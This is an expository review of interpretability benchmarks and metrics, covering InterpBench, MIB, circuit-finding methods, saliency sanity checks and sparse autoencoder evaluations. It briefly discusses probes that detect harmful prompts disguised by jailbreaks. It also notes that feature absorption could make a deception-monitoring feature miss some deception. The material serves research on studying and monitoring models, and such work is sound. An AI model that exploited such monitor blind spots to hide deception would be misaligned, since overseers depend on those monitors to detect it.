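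But compression can also change the algorithm. A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means they match. The original stored each number's destination by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed version seemed to store it as a single quantity. Although compression had changed little else, the program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

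### Training a network to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained new networks to copy the structure of compiled ones. Their benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 such networks, nearly all based on RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote some of the programs, and others came from an existing collection. One network performs a simplified version of the IOI task, using part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed.

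The method, strict interchange intervention training, starts by assigning each part of the compiled network to a component of the new one. The new network also has spare attention heads with no assigned role. Training then uses three losses:

total loss = *a* × interchange loss + *b* × strictness loss + *c* × behaviour loss,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that the researchers choose. For the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues took a training step on each loss in turn, and for later ones they minimised the sum.

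The interchange loss uses activation patching. Suppose the counting network receives "ac", for which the right output is 0, 0, and the researchers replace the output of its x-detecting component with that component's output for "xc". In the compiled network, this replacement makes the attention head average a 1 and a 0, and the output becomes 1, 1/2. The new network has to give the same result, so the chosen component must carry the information about which letters are x.

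The behaviour loss penalises wrong outputs when no component has been replaced. The strictness loss penalises any change in the output when the researchers replace a component that has no assigned role.

Strictness is needed because components outside the intended circuit can affect the output even when the network passes the interchange tests. Suppose a network should calculate 3*x* + 2 and its assigned component does so correctly, but one spare component adds *x* to the output and another subtracts it. The network always gives the right answer, and it passes every interchange test on the assigned component. But if *x* is 1 and someone gives the adding component its value for *x* = 4, the output changes from 5 to 8, an effect that the answer key leaves out. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the strictness loss, components outside the intended circuits often affected the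 output.

For the later models, they replaced a random half of the spare components at once. This makes the spare components less likely to compensate for one another the way backup heads in GPT-2 do.

### Is the intended circuit the real one?

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they passed all the interchange and strictness tests on held-out inputs. They then replaced components one at a time and counted how often the answer changed. In most models, replacing a component outside the circuit almost never changed the answer, whether the replacement was the component's value on another input or its average value.

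The result was worse when Gupta and colleagues set components to zero. In one model, which compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers. The strictness loss allows this because it only tests whether a component's variation affects the output. A component outside the circuit can add the same amount on every input, and setting it to zero removes that amount. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

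Gupta and colleagues also replaced everything outside the circuit with average values at once, much as researchers do to measure faithfulness. In the 14 models that choose between categories, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100%. In the counting model, no answers were within 0.05 of the right fraction, and only 84% were within 0.25. They think that replacing so many components at once puts a network into states it never encounters in normal use, and they expect the same problem in realistic models. If so, a correct circuit can fail a standard faithfulness test, and a method that searches for the most faithful circuit may have to add connections that the answer key counts as errors.

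InterpBench's networks resemble ordinary ones more than Tracr's do. For the counting task, InterpBench compares the weights in one layer with those of a network trained only to give right answers. The KL divergence between the two distributions of weights, which is 0 when they are identical, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the InterpBench network. The paper also runs ACDC on all three kinds of network and measures how accuracy changes as ACDC removes more components. Across five tasks, the results for ordinary networks had an average correlation of 0.57 with those for compiled networks and 0.80 with those for InterpBench networks.

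### Scoring by connections found and missed

When the correct circuit is known, researchers can count a method's mistakes directly. Suppose 15 of a network's 262 possible connections form the circuit, and a method proposes 20 connections, 10 of which are correct. The method has found 10 of the 15 true connections (67%) and wrongly included 10 of the other 247 (4%).

Most methods have a threshold that controls how many connections they propose. Plotting the share of true connections a method finds against the share of false ones it includes, at many thresholds, gives a curve. The area under this curve, called the AUROC, is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random guessing. If a method gives every connection a score, the AUROC is the chance that a random true connection scores higher than a random false one.

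Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with four other methods on the 16 main models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster than ACDC because it uses gradients to estimate, all at once, the effect of patching each connection. A variant, EAP-IG, averages several gradients for a better estimate. Subnetwork probing learns which components or connections it can switch off without harming performance.

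ACDC and EAP-IG did best, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Probing individual connections came a close third. Probing whole components was clearly worse than ACDC (*p* ≈ 0.0004), although the two had seemed about equally good when Conmy and colleagues scored them mainly against circuits people had found. Plain EAP came last.

EAP may have done poorly partly because of how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models passed every test. In two comparisons from 2026, EAP also came much closer to the best methods. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted the connections that each method missed or wrongly included. EAP averaged 3.61 errors per model, EAP-IG 2.98, and their own method, CircuitLasso, 3.16.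 CircuitLasso took a third of EAP-IG's time. It doesn't need to patch anything, because it records a network's internal values on many inputs and uses regression to find which components predict which others. For all three methods, at least 72% of the errors were missed connections. If real models gave the same pattern, someone using one of these methods to find everything involved in a dangerous behaviour would be more likely to miss a part than to include one that isn't involved.

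In the other comparison, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) found that the best-scoring method depends on which points are used to draw the ROC curve. EAP-IG had the highest median AUROC when they measured each method at the same ten circuit sizes, but ACDC did when they used every available threshold.

A method with a high AUROC can also make many mistakes, because most connections lie outside the circuit. In the example above, the method included only 4% of the connections outside the circuit, but these made up half of its proposed circuit. Tan and colleagues' method had a median AUROC of 0.946, but when they limited it to as many connections as the true circuit had, a median of 53% of its choices were right, and it found 46% of the true connections. ACDC and EAP did better on both measures despite slightly lower AUROCs.

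The benchmark also contains fewer distinct circuits than models. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 of the 84 models based on RASP programs because they had the same circuit as a model they kept, and one more because the released version was defective, leaving 35. Many of the programs apply a single function to each number, such as squaring it or adding 1, which probably explains most of the duplicates.

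### Furman's dilemma

In an online discussion, Zach Furman warned researchers against bringing the habits of benchmark-driven machine learning into interpretability. He argued that a score such as ImageNet accuracy quickly eliminates bad ideas, but that no comparable score shows that someone has understood a network. He recalled a study in which researchers applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor. They got plausible results that did not explain how the chip works, and they could tell only because they already knew its design.

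An InterpBench co-author asked why the field shouldn't require methods to work on models with a known answer. The many doubts about a method would then reduce to whether the test model is realistic enough. The co-author presented InterpBench as an attempt at this and thought researchers could keep improving on it with better execution.

Furman agreed that the research was valuable but saw a dilemma. If researchers train a model realistically, they don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training or the algorithm itself may be unrealistic. He didn't think the problem was unsolvable, but he concluded that people can't trust a rising score on InterpBench the way they might trust one on an ordinary test of what models can do.

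The author's hope has some support, since InterpBench's networks are measurably closer to ordinary ones than Tracr's. Gupta and colleagues also suggest improvements, such as putting many circuits in one model and assigning roles to parts of attention heads. But in their comparison, networks trained without the strictness loss were slightly more like ordinary ones under ACDC, with a correlation of 0.86 instead of 0.80. The difference is too small to rely on, but it fits the dilemma, since we would expect it if forcing a network to follow the answer key makes it less natural.

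Realistic weights are also easier to produce than realistic algorithms. A network can have a natural-looking spread of weights and still run an algorithm that ordinary training would never produce. Weiss and colleagues found that transformers trained on a task only occasionally arrived at the RASP solution. In one experiment, they got a close match by also training the attention heads to follow the program's attention patterns. If language models often solve problems without anything like a short program, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn suspected of one small network, then even a perfect version of InterpBench would test methods on an unrepresentative kind of computation.

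Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench won't work on the most advanced language models. Both views are reasonable if the small models are easier in every relevant way. EAP's results suggest that they may not be, because a method that relies on gradients could fail on a network with unusually small gradients and still work on an ordinary one. A failure is good evidence against a method only once researchers have ruled out such causes.

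### A benchmark built on InterpBench

Methods such as ACDC identify which components matter, but people still have to work out what each one does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do that work. The test required circuits whose parts had known roles, which InterpBench provided because each component could be traced to a line of a RASP program. Most of its circuits were also obscure, and Khan and colleagues left out the IOI models because their circuit is too famous for a fair test.

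Khan and colleagues' benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, covers 84 circuits with 163 components. They gave each component a short description and one of five labels, such as "aggregator" for one that combines information from several positions. The agent receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. For each component, it examines the internal values, proposes a role and writes code to test the proposal by changing the component. It then describes what the whole circuit does.

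They tested the agent with four language models, then tried three of them on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model:

| Model behind the agent | Components labelled correctly | Circuits described correctly | Llama components explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1 of 10 |
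| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | Not tested |

The labels are easier to guess than they look. An agent that always answered "mapper", the most common label, would be right for 72 of the 163 components (44%). The average circuit has only two components, and some have just one.

Gemini's results suggest caution in relying on the benchmark's ranking. Gemini described the artificial circuits best but did worst on Llama, where it often treated signals that accompanied the answer as causes of it. Ten components from one circuit can't establish a general pattern. But the Llama circuit contains components that look important and have little effect when changed. A small network trained to keep unassigned components from affecting the output gives an agent little practice with such components.

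An agent can also score well without doing much interpretability. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their prescribed steps. It described the circuits as accurately as their own agent running on the same model (both scored 76.7%). But it tested its explanation by changing a component in only 15 cases, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

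InterpBench saved Khan and colleagues a lot of work. When Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 networks of the same kind, only eight were usable, because 21 failed to reproduce their programs' behaviour and one program took too long to compile. Having InterpBench available probably influenced the form of Khan and colleagues' project more than its subject, which they chose because explaining circuits still depends on slow human work. Tan and colleagues depend on InterpBench more directly, because their main method learns to find circuits from examples with known right answers, which ordinary language models can't provide. Without InterpBench or something like it, they would have had to build the training data first or choose a different project.

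## A public leaderboard for interpretability methods

InterpBench also supplies one of the networks in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. MIB brings the common task framework to interpretability, with shared training data, hidden test data and a leaderboard that anyone can enter. In September 2026, a new method led the circuit-finding ranking, with nearly three times the runner-up's average score. But its circuits do worse than randomly chosen components on MIB's other circuit score.

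### Tasks, models and hidden data

In MIB's circuit track, entrants rank the parts of a language model, or the connections between them, by how much they matter to a task. In its causal-variable track, entrants look for where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25.

The two tracks share four tasks. The first is indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task from research on GPT-2, and the second is arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. The third is a set of multiple-choice questions that contain their own answers ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). The fourth is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard version. The causal-variable track adds questions about cities, such as which continent Paris is on.

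IOI and arithmetic were already familiar to researchers, which makes it easier to check a new method against earlier findings. Mueller and colleagues chose the other two tasks because researchers had not studied them extensively. This should reduce the risk of hill climbing on familiar examples, at least until people have competed on the new tasks for a few years.

The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion weights. MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, which leaves 12 pairs for the circuit track. The benchmark therefore gives researchers little practice in explaining why models fail.

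Entrants upload their circuits, and the leaderboard scores them on examples the entrants can't see. For IOI, the hidden examples use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. But some of the hidden sets are small. The multiple-choice set has only 50 questions, so an accuracy of 90% on it would have a standard error of about four percentage points.

### Two scores for a circuit

Faithfulness, which is 1 when a circuit matches the full model, describes a single circuit, but MIB has to compare methods that can each produce circuits of many sizes. Entrants therefore supply circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections, and MIB plots faithfulness *f* against the share of connections kept, *k*. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the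 curve and 1, and lower is better:

CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, both from *k* = 0 to 1.

Suppose a method's circuits have faithfulness 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1 at sizes 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its two ends, which gives

CPR = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.805

CMD = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.195.

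If the third value rises from 0.9 to 1.2, the scores become

CPR = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.94

CMD = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.24.

The change improves CPR and worsens CMD. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the two attention heads in GPT-2 that lower the right name's score.

Mueller and colleagues defined two scores, CPR and CMD, because researchers use the word "circuit" in two senses. CPR suits researchers who mean the part of a model that performs a task well, and CMD suits those who mean the smallest part that replicates the model's behaviour, including its failures.

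Both scores depend mostly on large circuits. Seven of the nine circuits contain at most 10% of the connections, but that range makes up a tenth of the area, while half of the area lies between 50% and 100%. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that even a random ordering gets a CPR of about 0.25. Its faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit includes half of the model, then rises to 1, and the triangle under that line has an area of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The corresponding CMD is about 0.75.

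### The first results

In the circuit track, methods that estimate importance from gradients and methods that learn which parts to keep did best. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) beat most others. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, for example, a random ordering had a CMD of 0.72, plain EAP 0.15 and EAP-IG 0.02. Ranking connections worked better than ranking whole components, and replacing values with those from a different input worked better than replacing them with averages.

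The methods ranked somewhat differently on the InterpBench network, for which the right circuit is known. The version of EAP-IG that scored 0.02 on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.71 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.73 for plain EAP and 0.78 for a version of EAP that uses averages. Results from a single small network aren't enough to establish which ranking is right, and nobody can check the ranking on real models directly because their correct circuits are unknown.

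In the causal-variable track, researchers test a variable's proposed location in a model by copying the value there from one input to another. For example, 13 + 25 needs no carry, while 17 + 25 does. If researchers copy only the carry from the second sum into the first, a model that stores the carry there should answer 48 instead of 38. A method's score is the share of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

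The methods differ in how they divide up a model's internal values. Some select individual neurons, which here means single numbers in a list of internal values. Others select features from a sparse autoencoder. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses examples with known answers to learn a rotation of the values that isolates the variable. These are the scores for Llama-3.1, averaged over its layers:

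| What researchers copy | City's continent | City's country | Carried digit | Position of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values at once | 53% | 47% | 35% | 46% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64% | 50% | 38% | 58% |
| Selected neurons | 68% | 53% | 47% | 66% |
| DAS | 75% | 58% | 54% | 77% |

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. Mueller and colleagues report one exception, the continent variable in the model Gemma-2. The comparison seems fair, since the same procedure selected both. However, it only covers variables that researchers named in advance, and people also use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts nobody has thought of.

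Mueller and colleagues conclude that MIB allows meaningful comparisons and increases their confidence that the field has made real progress. The results give this some support. EAP-IG, a refinement of EAP, did much better than EAP on the same real models, and the poor result for a popular method shows that the benchmark can give unwelcome results. The progress is in locating the parts of a model that matter for a task, and MIB doesn't test whether anyone can explain what those parts do.

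### The 2025 shared task

Later in 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods, with three teams in the circuit track and one in the causal-variable track.

The number of separate groups was even smaller. Eight of the nine people on the causal-variable team had also entered the circuit track. Another circuit team included two of the competition's organisers, and four of its members had helped to build MIB. Wikle and colleagues warned about this kind of overlap in other fields, though scoring on a private test set limits the harm. The low turnout also suggests that a leaderboard doesn't automatically attract many entrants, at least in its first year.

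All three circuit teams entered results for two models small enough to run cheaply:

| Model and task | Score | Best baseline | Combined methods | Edge selection | Whole paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | CPR | 2.30 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| GPT-2, IOI | CMD | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | CPR | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | CMD | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
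| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | CPR | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | CMD | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 | Not entered |

Philipp Mondorf's team got the best CPR on all three pairs by combining methods. Their strongest entry averaged the importance scores from three versions of EAP and a fourth method that learns which connections to remove. Averaging helps when the methods make different mistakes, so the gain is evidence that the individual scores are noisy.

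In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, the edge-selection entry, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the importance scores from EAP-IG but built circuits from them differently. When they recalculated the scores on ten resamples of the data, 9.1% of GPT-2's connections switched between helping and hurting performance on IOI, so they filtered out connections whose effect was uncertain. They also set a minimum share of helpful connections and replaced the usual step-by-step selection with a program that finds the best total score for a given circuit size.

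Arad and colleagues describe this entry's CMD scores as especially strong. Rounded to two decimals, its CMD was better than that of the EAP-IG version it built on for three of the nine pairs it entered, equal for three and worse for three. It did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14. Its CPR was higher on seven of the nine pairs.

Nikankin and colleagues found that their selection program was much better than the usual procedure at maximising the total importance of the chosen connections, but the resulting circuits were hardly more faithful. They suggest that the importance scores are inaccurate. If so, researchers need better estimates of importance more than better ways of selecting connections.

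The two scores conflicted in their validation results for IOI in Qwen-2.5, where filtering out uncertain connections improved CPR from 2.26 to 2.62 but worsened CMD from 0.025 to 0.285. The team used different combinations of techniques for the two scores, and tuned the share of helpful connections for each model and task. An entrant can therefore submit two quite different circuits for the same behaviour.

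The third circuit team, led by Nicolò Brunello, took the most distinctive approach, measuring the effect of an entire path through the network, from input to output, instead of one connection at a time. This worked well for IOI in GPT-2 but badly in Qwen-2.5. The method may work poorly on other models, or it may need the tuning that older methods have already had.

In the causal-variable track, Lea Hirlimann's team extended DAS with non-linear functions. On Llama-3.1, this raised the score for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for its continent from 75% to 84%. It didn't help with the carried digit, where the extended method scored 53% and DAS scored 54%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use, so they want further checks before anyone treats these gains as discoveries about the model.

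Most of the competition's gains in finding circuits came from ensembling and regularisation, which averaged noisy scores and filtered out unstable ones. These are useful improvements in measurement, but they add little to the understanding of how the models do the tasks. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner because the best method depended on the evaluation score, and they didn't compare running times.

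### A record score in 2026

Arora's team took first place in the circuit track with a method called Matryoshka attribution (MAttr). Their average CPR was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and they led on every model-task pair, by 46% to 343%.

MAttr learns a score for every component. Each training step picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring components, and replaces the others with their values on a different input. It then adjusts the scores to increase the logit difference between the right answer and the other answer. Because every size is equally likely, training maximises the average logit difference across circuit sizes, which is very close to maximising CPR. Adversarial training similarly optimises the robustness benchmark's score.

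A CPR of 5.6 means that, on average, adding the circuit to an empty model raises the logit difference 5.6 times as much as adding the whole model does, so the circuit greatly exaggerates the model's preference for the right answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has no upper limit and that very high values at some sizes can hide low values at others. They propose another measure, compactness, which is based on how often a circuit ranks the right answer above the alternative and gives more weight to small circuits. MAttr beat integrated gradients on compactness for some types of component and came close behind for others.

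In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared MAttr with their own method, JuntaLearner, on MIB's public test data. They found that most of MAttr's lead in CPR came from faithfulness above 1. They summed 1 − CMD over the 12 pairs and got 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr. Dividing by 12 gives an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr, compared with about 0.75 for a random ordering.

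This comparison is limited because it used circuits made of whole components, while the leading entry on the leaderboard ranks connections, and because the team had an interest in the result. The team also reports that MAttr's faithfulness rose somewhat earlier as circuits grew, so it still led on a measure that favours small circuits and gives no credit for faithfulness above 1. MAttr is therefore good at finding important components, but its CPR greatly overstates how closely its circuits match the model. This fits Goodhart's law, although MIB's second score made the problem easy to detect.

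Vaidyanathan and colleagues also removed circuits from models, which MIB doesn't do. They measured how much this reduced performance on the intended task, then subtracted the average damage to other tasks. On their own set of 15 pairs, JuntaLearner's default settings averaged 0.48 and MAttr averaged 0.36. MAttr's worst score was slightly negative, meaning that removing the circuit harmed other tasks more, on average, than the intended one. This test is more relevant than CPR to someone who wants to disable a behaviour. JuntaLearner may have an advantage on this test because its training disrupts the circuit itself, while MAttr's training disrupts everything else.

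Other researchers used MIB in 2026 mostly to report results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes an attribution method, RelP, that had the best CMD on three of Llama-3.1's five tasks and the second-best on the other two. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) tests a correction to attribution patching and finds substantial gains on MIB, though IOI in Gemma-2 is the main exception.

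MIB may also have made it easier to study a problem that isn't on the leaderboard. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) follows MIB's classification of methods to study anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. The project needed its own measure of success, so a ready-made score can't explain the choice of topic.

### What a leading circuit reveals about a model

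A good CPR shows that a method has found components that support the right answer on one task. It doesn't rule out a different circuit that would score as well, and Chen and colleagues' results for IOI suggest there might be one. Researchers can learn more by examining the circuits themselves. Arora and colleagues found that MAttr ranked the same two attention heads in Llama-3.1 highly for subtraction, addition and calculations with months. This agrees with earlier research and suggests that the model reuses some components for different kinds of arithmetic.

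A low CMD doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit also captures the model's failures. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this more directly by checking whether circuits give the same wrong answers as the model. On MIB's harder science questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

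Part of this gap arises because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and small changes can then switch which answer the model picks. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several of the gaps on science questions shrank. On the easier science questions, Gemma-2 still had gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points for circuits with 5% to 20% of its connections.

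They then returned to the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2. The circuit reproduced only 14.2% of the model's errors on a new test set. After they added 63 combinations of attention head and word position, it reproduced 75.1%, and its agreement with the model's correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. This improvement would probably barely change MIB's two scores, because both average over all the test sentences, and GPT-2 got only 225 of the 26,000 wrong.

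## Metrics for attribution maps and sparse autoencoders

An attribution map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's answer, and a sparse autoencoder extracts features from a language model. Researchers can't run these maps or features and compare their behaviour with the full model's, as they can with a circuit. Nobody knows the right map or the right features, so researchers relied on metrics that were easy to calculate. Later tests with random weights and random rankings showed that a good score was often little evidence that a map or a set of features was right.

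### Attribution maps

An attribution method scores each pixel in an image by its importance to a classifier's output. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. People often judged the resulting maps by whether they looked sensible. A deletion score is more objective. Researchers blank out the pixels a map ranks highest, rerun the classifier and measure how far its accuracy falls. A larger fall is supposed to indicate a better map.

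Classifiers don't normally see images with most of the pixels missing, and the unfamiliarity alone can make them fail. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked out 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The lost information therefore accounted for only about 13 percentage points of the drop, and the unfamiliar look of the images accounted for the other 63.

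In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explains how the trained network does it should change. Maps from plain gradients changed, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation barely did. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. Inspection by eye hadn't exposed the problem because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation.

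Hooker and colleagues built a benchmark that tests attribution methods by retraining. They removed each method's highest-ranked pixels from the training and test images, trained five new networks and measured the fall in accuracy. On three large datasets, the basic methods did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combined 15 noisy estimates did much better, but a third that combined them differently did worse than a single estimate.

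Both tests have weaknesses. The retrained network isn't the one people wanted to explain, and it can learn to use other pixels that carry the same information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing one method's maps improved their result on the retraining test, so the test may partly reward smoothness. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the random-weights test depends on the data. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. The 2018 result is still good evidence that a map can look right without explaining anything, but it doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is useless.

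### The objective and the trade-off curve

A language model seems to represent many concepts with fewer numbers, so a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. Each concept may have its own direction, with only a few directions in use at once. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version. For a list of internal values *x*, the autoencoder calculates feature activations *h* and a reconstruction *x̂*:

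*h* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*ₔ*h* + *b*ₔ,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to minimise

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*hⱼ*|.

A sparse autoencoder's loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The penalty is the sum of the activations multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. Suppose one solution has an error of 1 and activations that add up to 10, while a sparser one has an error of 4 and activations that add up to 5. With λ = 0.5, their losses are 6 and 6.5, so the first is better. With λ = 1, their losses are 11 and 9, so the sparser one is better.

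Training with several values of λ produces a trade-off curve, which plots the quality of the reconstruction against the average number of active features. A common measure of quality is the loss recovered:

(*H*\* − *H*₀) / (*H* − *H*₀),

where *H* is the language model's normal error in predicting the next word, *H*\* is its error when the reconstruction replaces the original values, and *H*₀ is its error when zeros replace them. If these are 2, 2.2 and 10, the autoencoder recovers 7.8/8, or 97.5%.

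Plotting the curve requires no labelled data and no decision about what the autoencoder is for. A researcher could change one part of the design, train it at several levels of sparsity and publish the result if the new curve lay above the old one. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and JumpReLU zeroes any feature below a learned threshold. Karvonen and colleagues list ten newer designs and report that most came from attempts to improve this trade-off. They think many researchers defaulted to the curve because other evaluations were too narrow.

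A better sparsity-reconstruction curve can come with worse features. In theory, an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible input its own feature. Those features would explain nothing, even though the autoencoder would reconstruct every input perfectly with only one feature active at a time.

A more realistic problem is feature absorption. If an autoencoder has one feature for "mammal" and another for "pig", both should be active on the word "pig". But the autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two if the "pig" feature also encodes the information about mammals and the "mammal" feature becomes "mammals except pigs". The reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity is better, but anyone who relies on the mammal feature will miss the pigs. Someone who monitored a model with a feature for deception could miss some kinds of deception in the same way.

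### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once had two main goals, scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. The team hoped the autoencoders would make any of a model's internal values readable. It spent much of 2024 on this work and found designs, including JumpReLU, that improved the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction error. It later concluded that its first six months had taught it little about whether this hope was realistic. Perfect reconstruction would have been impressive, but nobody knew what a lower error would let people do.

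In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks that the detector had not seen in training. Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values fitted to labelled examples. They expected a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features to do better on the new jailbreaks because it would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

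The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where 1 is perfect. A probe using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the autoencoder's reconstructions. Its AUROC was lower than that of a probe fitted to the original values, by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had discarded information that the probe needed, and testing only on familiar prompts would barely have shown the loss.

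The comparison wasn't entirely fair to autoencoders. While inspecting the autoencoder's features, the team noticed that one for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data, which probably improved the linear probe too. It also came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder should outperform the probe, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

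Smith and colleagues wouldn't have changed direction because of this experiment alone, but other groups were getting similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that probes built on autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the data shifted. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline. The two projects shared two authors, so they weren't fully independent.

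The DeepMind team lowered the priority of its research on improving autoencoders. It speculated that the field had invested too much in them and advised others to spend much less effort on hill climbing along the curve. The team had taken up autoencoders because they seemed promising, so the curve didn't lead it to choose the problem. But the curve did influence which version of the problem the team worked on, and it gave the team little reason to reconsider. The practical tests later helped change the team's choice of problem.

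In a later experiment, Smith and colleagues changed the sparsity penalty to discourage features that are active on more than 10% of words, which are often impossible to interpret. Reconstruction became slightly worse at the same sparsity, but the remaining features were about as interpretable as before or more so. A researcher who judged the change only by reconstruction and sparsity would have rejected it.

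The usual measure of interpretability can miss this improvement too. A language model reads passages where a feature is active, describes the feature, and uses the description to predict where else it will be active. Researchers score these predictions and usually average the scores over features. Suppose 990 features are readable and each is active on 0.1% of words, while 10 are unreadable and each is active on half of all words. Then 99% of the features are readable, but about one readable feature and five unreadable ones are active on a typical word. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting an average that gives more weight to frequently active features.

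### Whether SAEBench offers better numbers

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight metrics. These included reconstruction, interpretability, absorption, the removal of dangerous knowledge, and whether people could change one fact without disturbing related ones. For example, if people edit a model so that it places Paris in Japan, it should still answer that people in Paris speak French.

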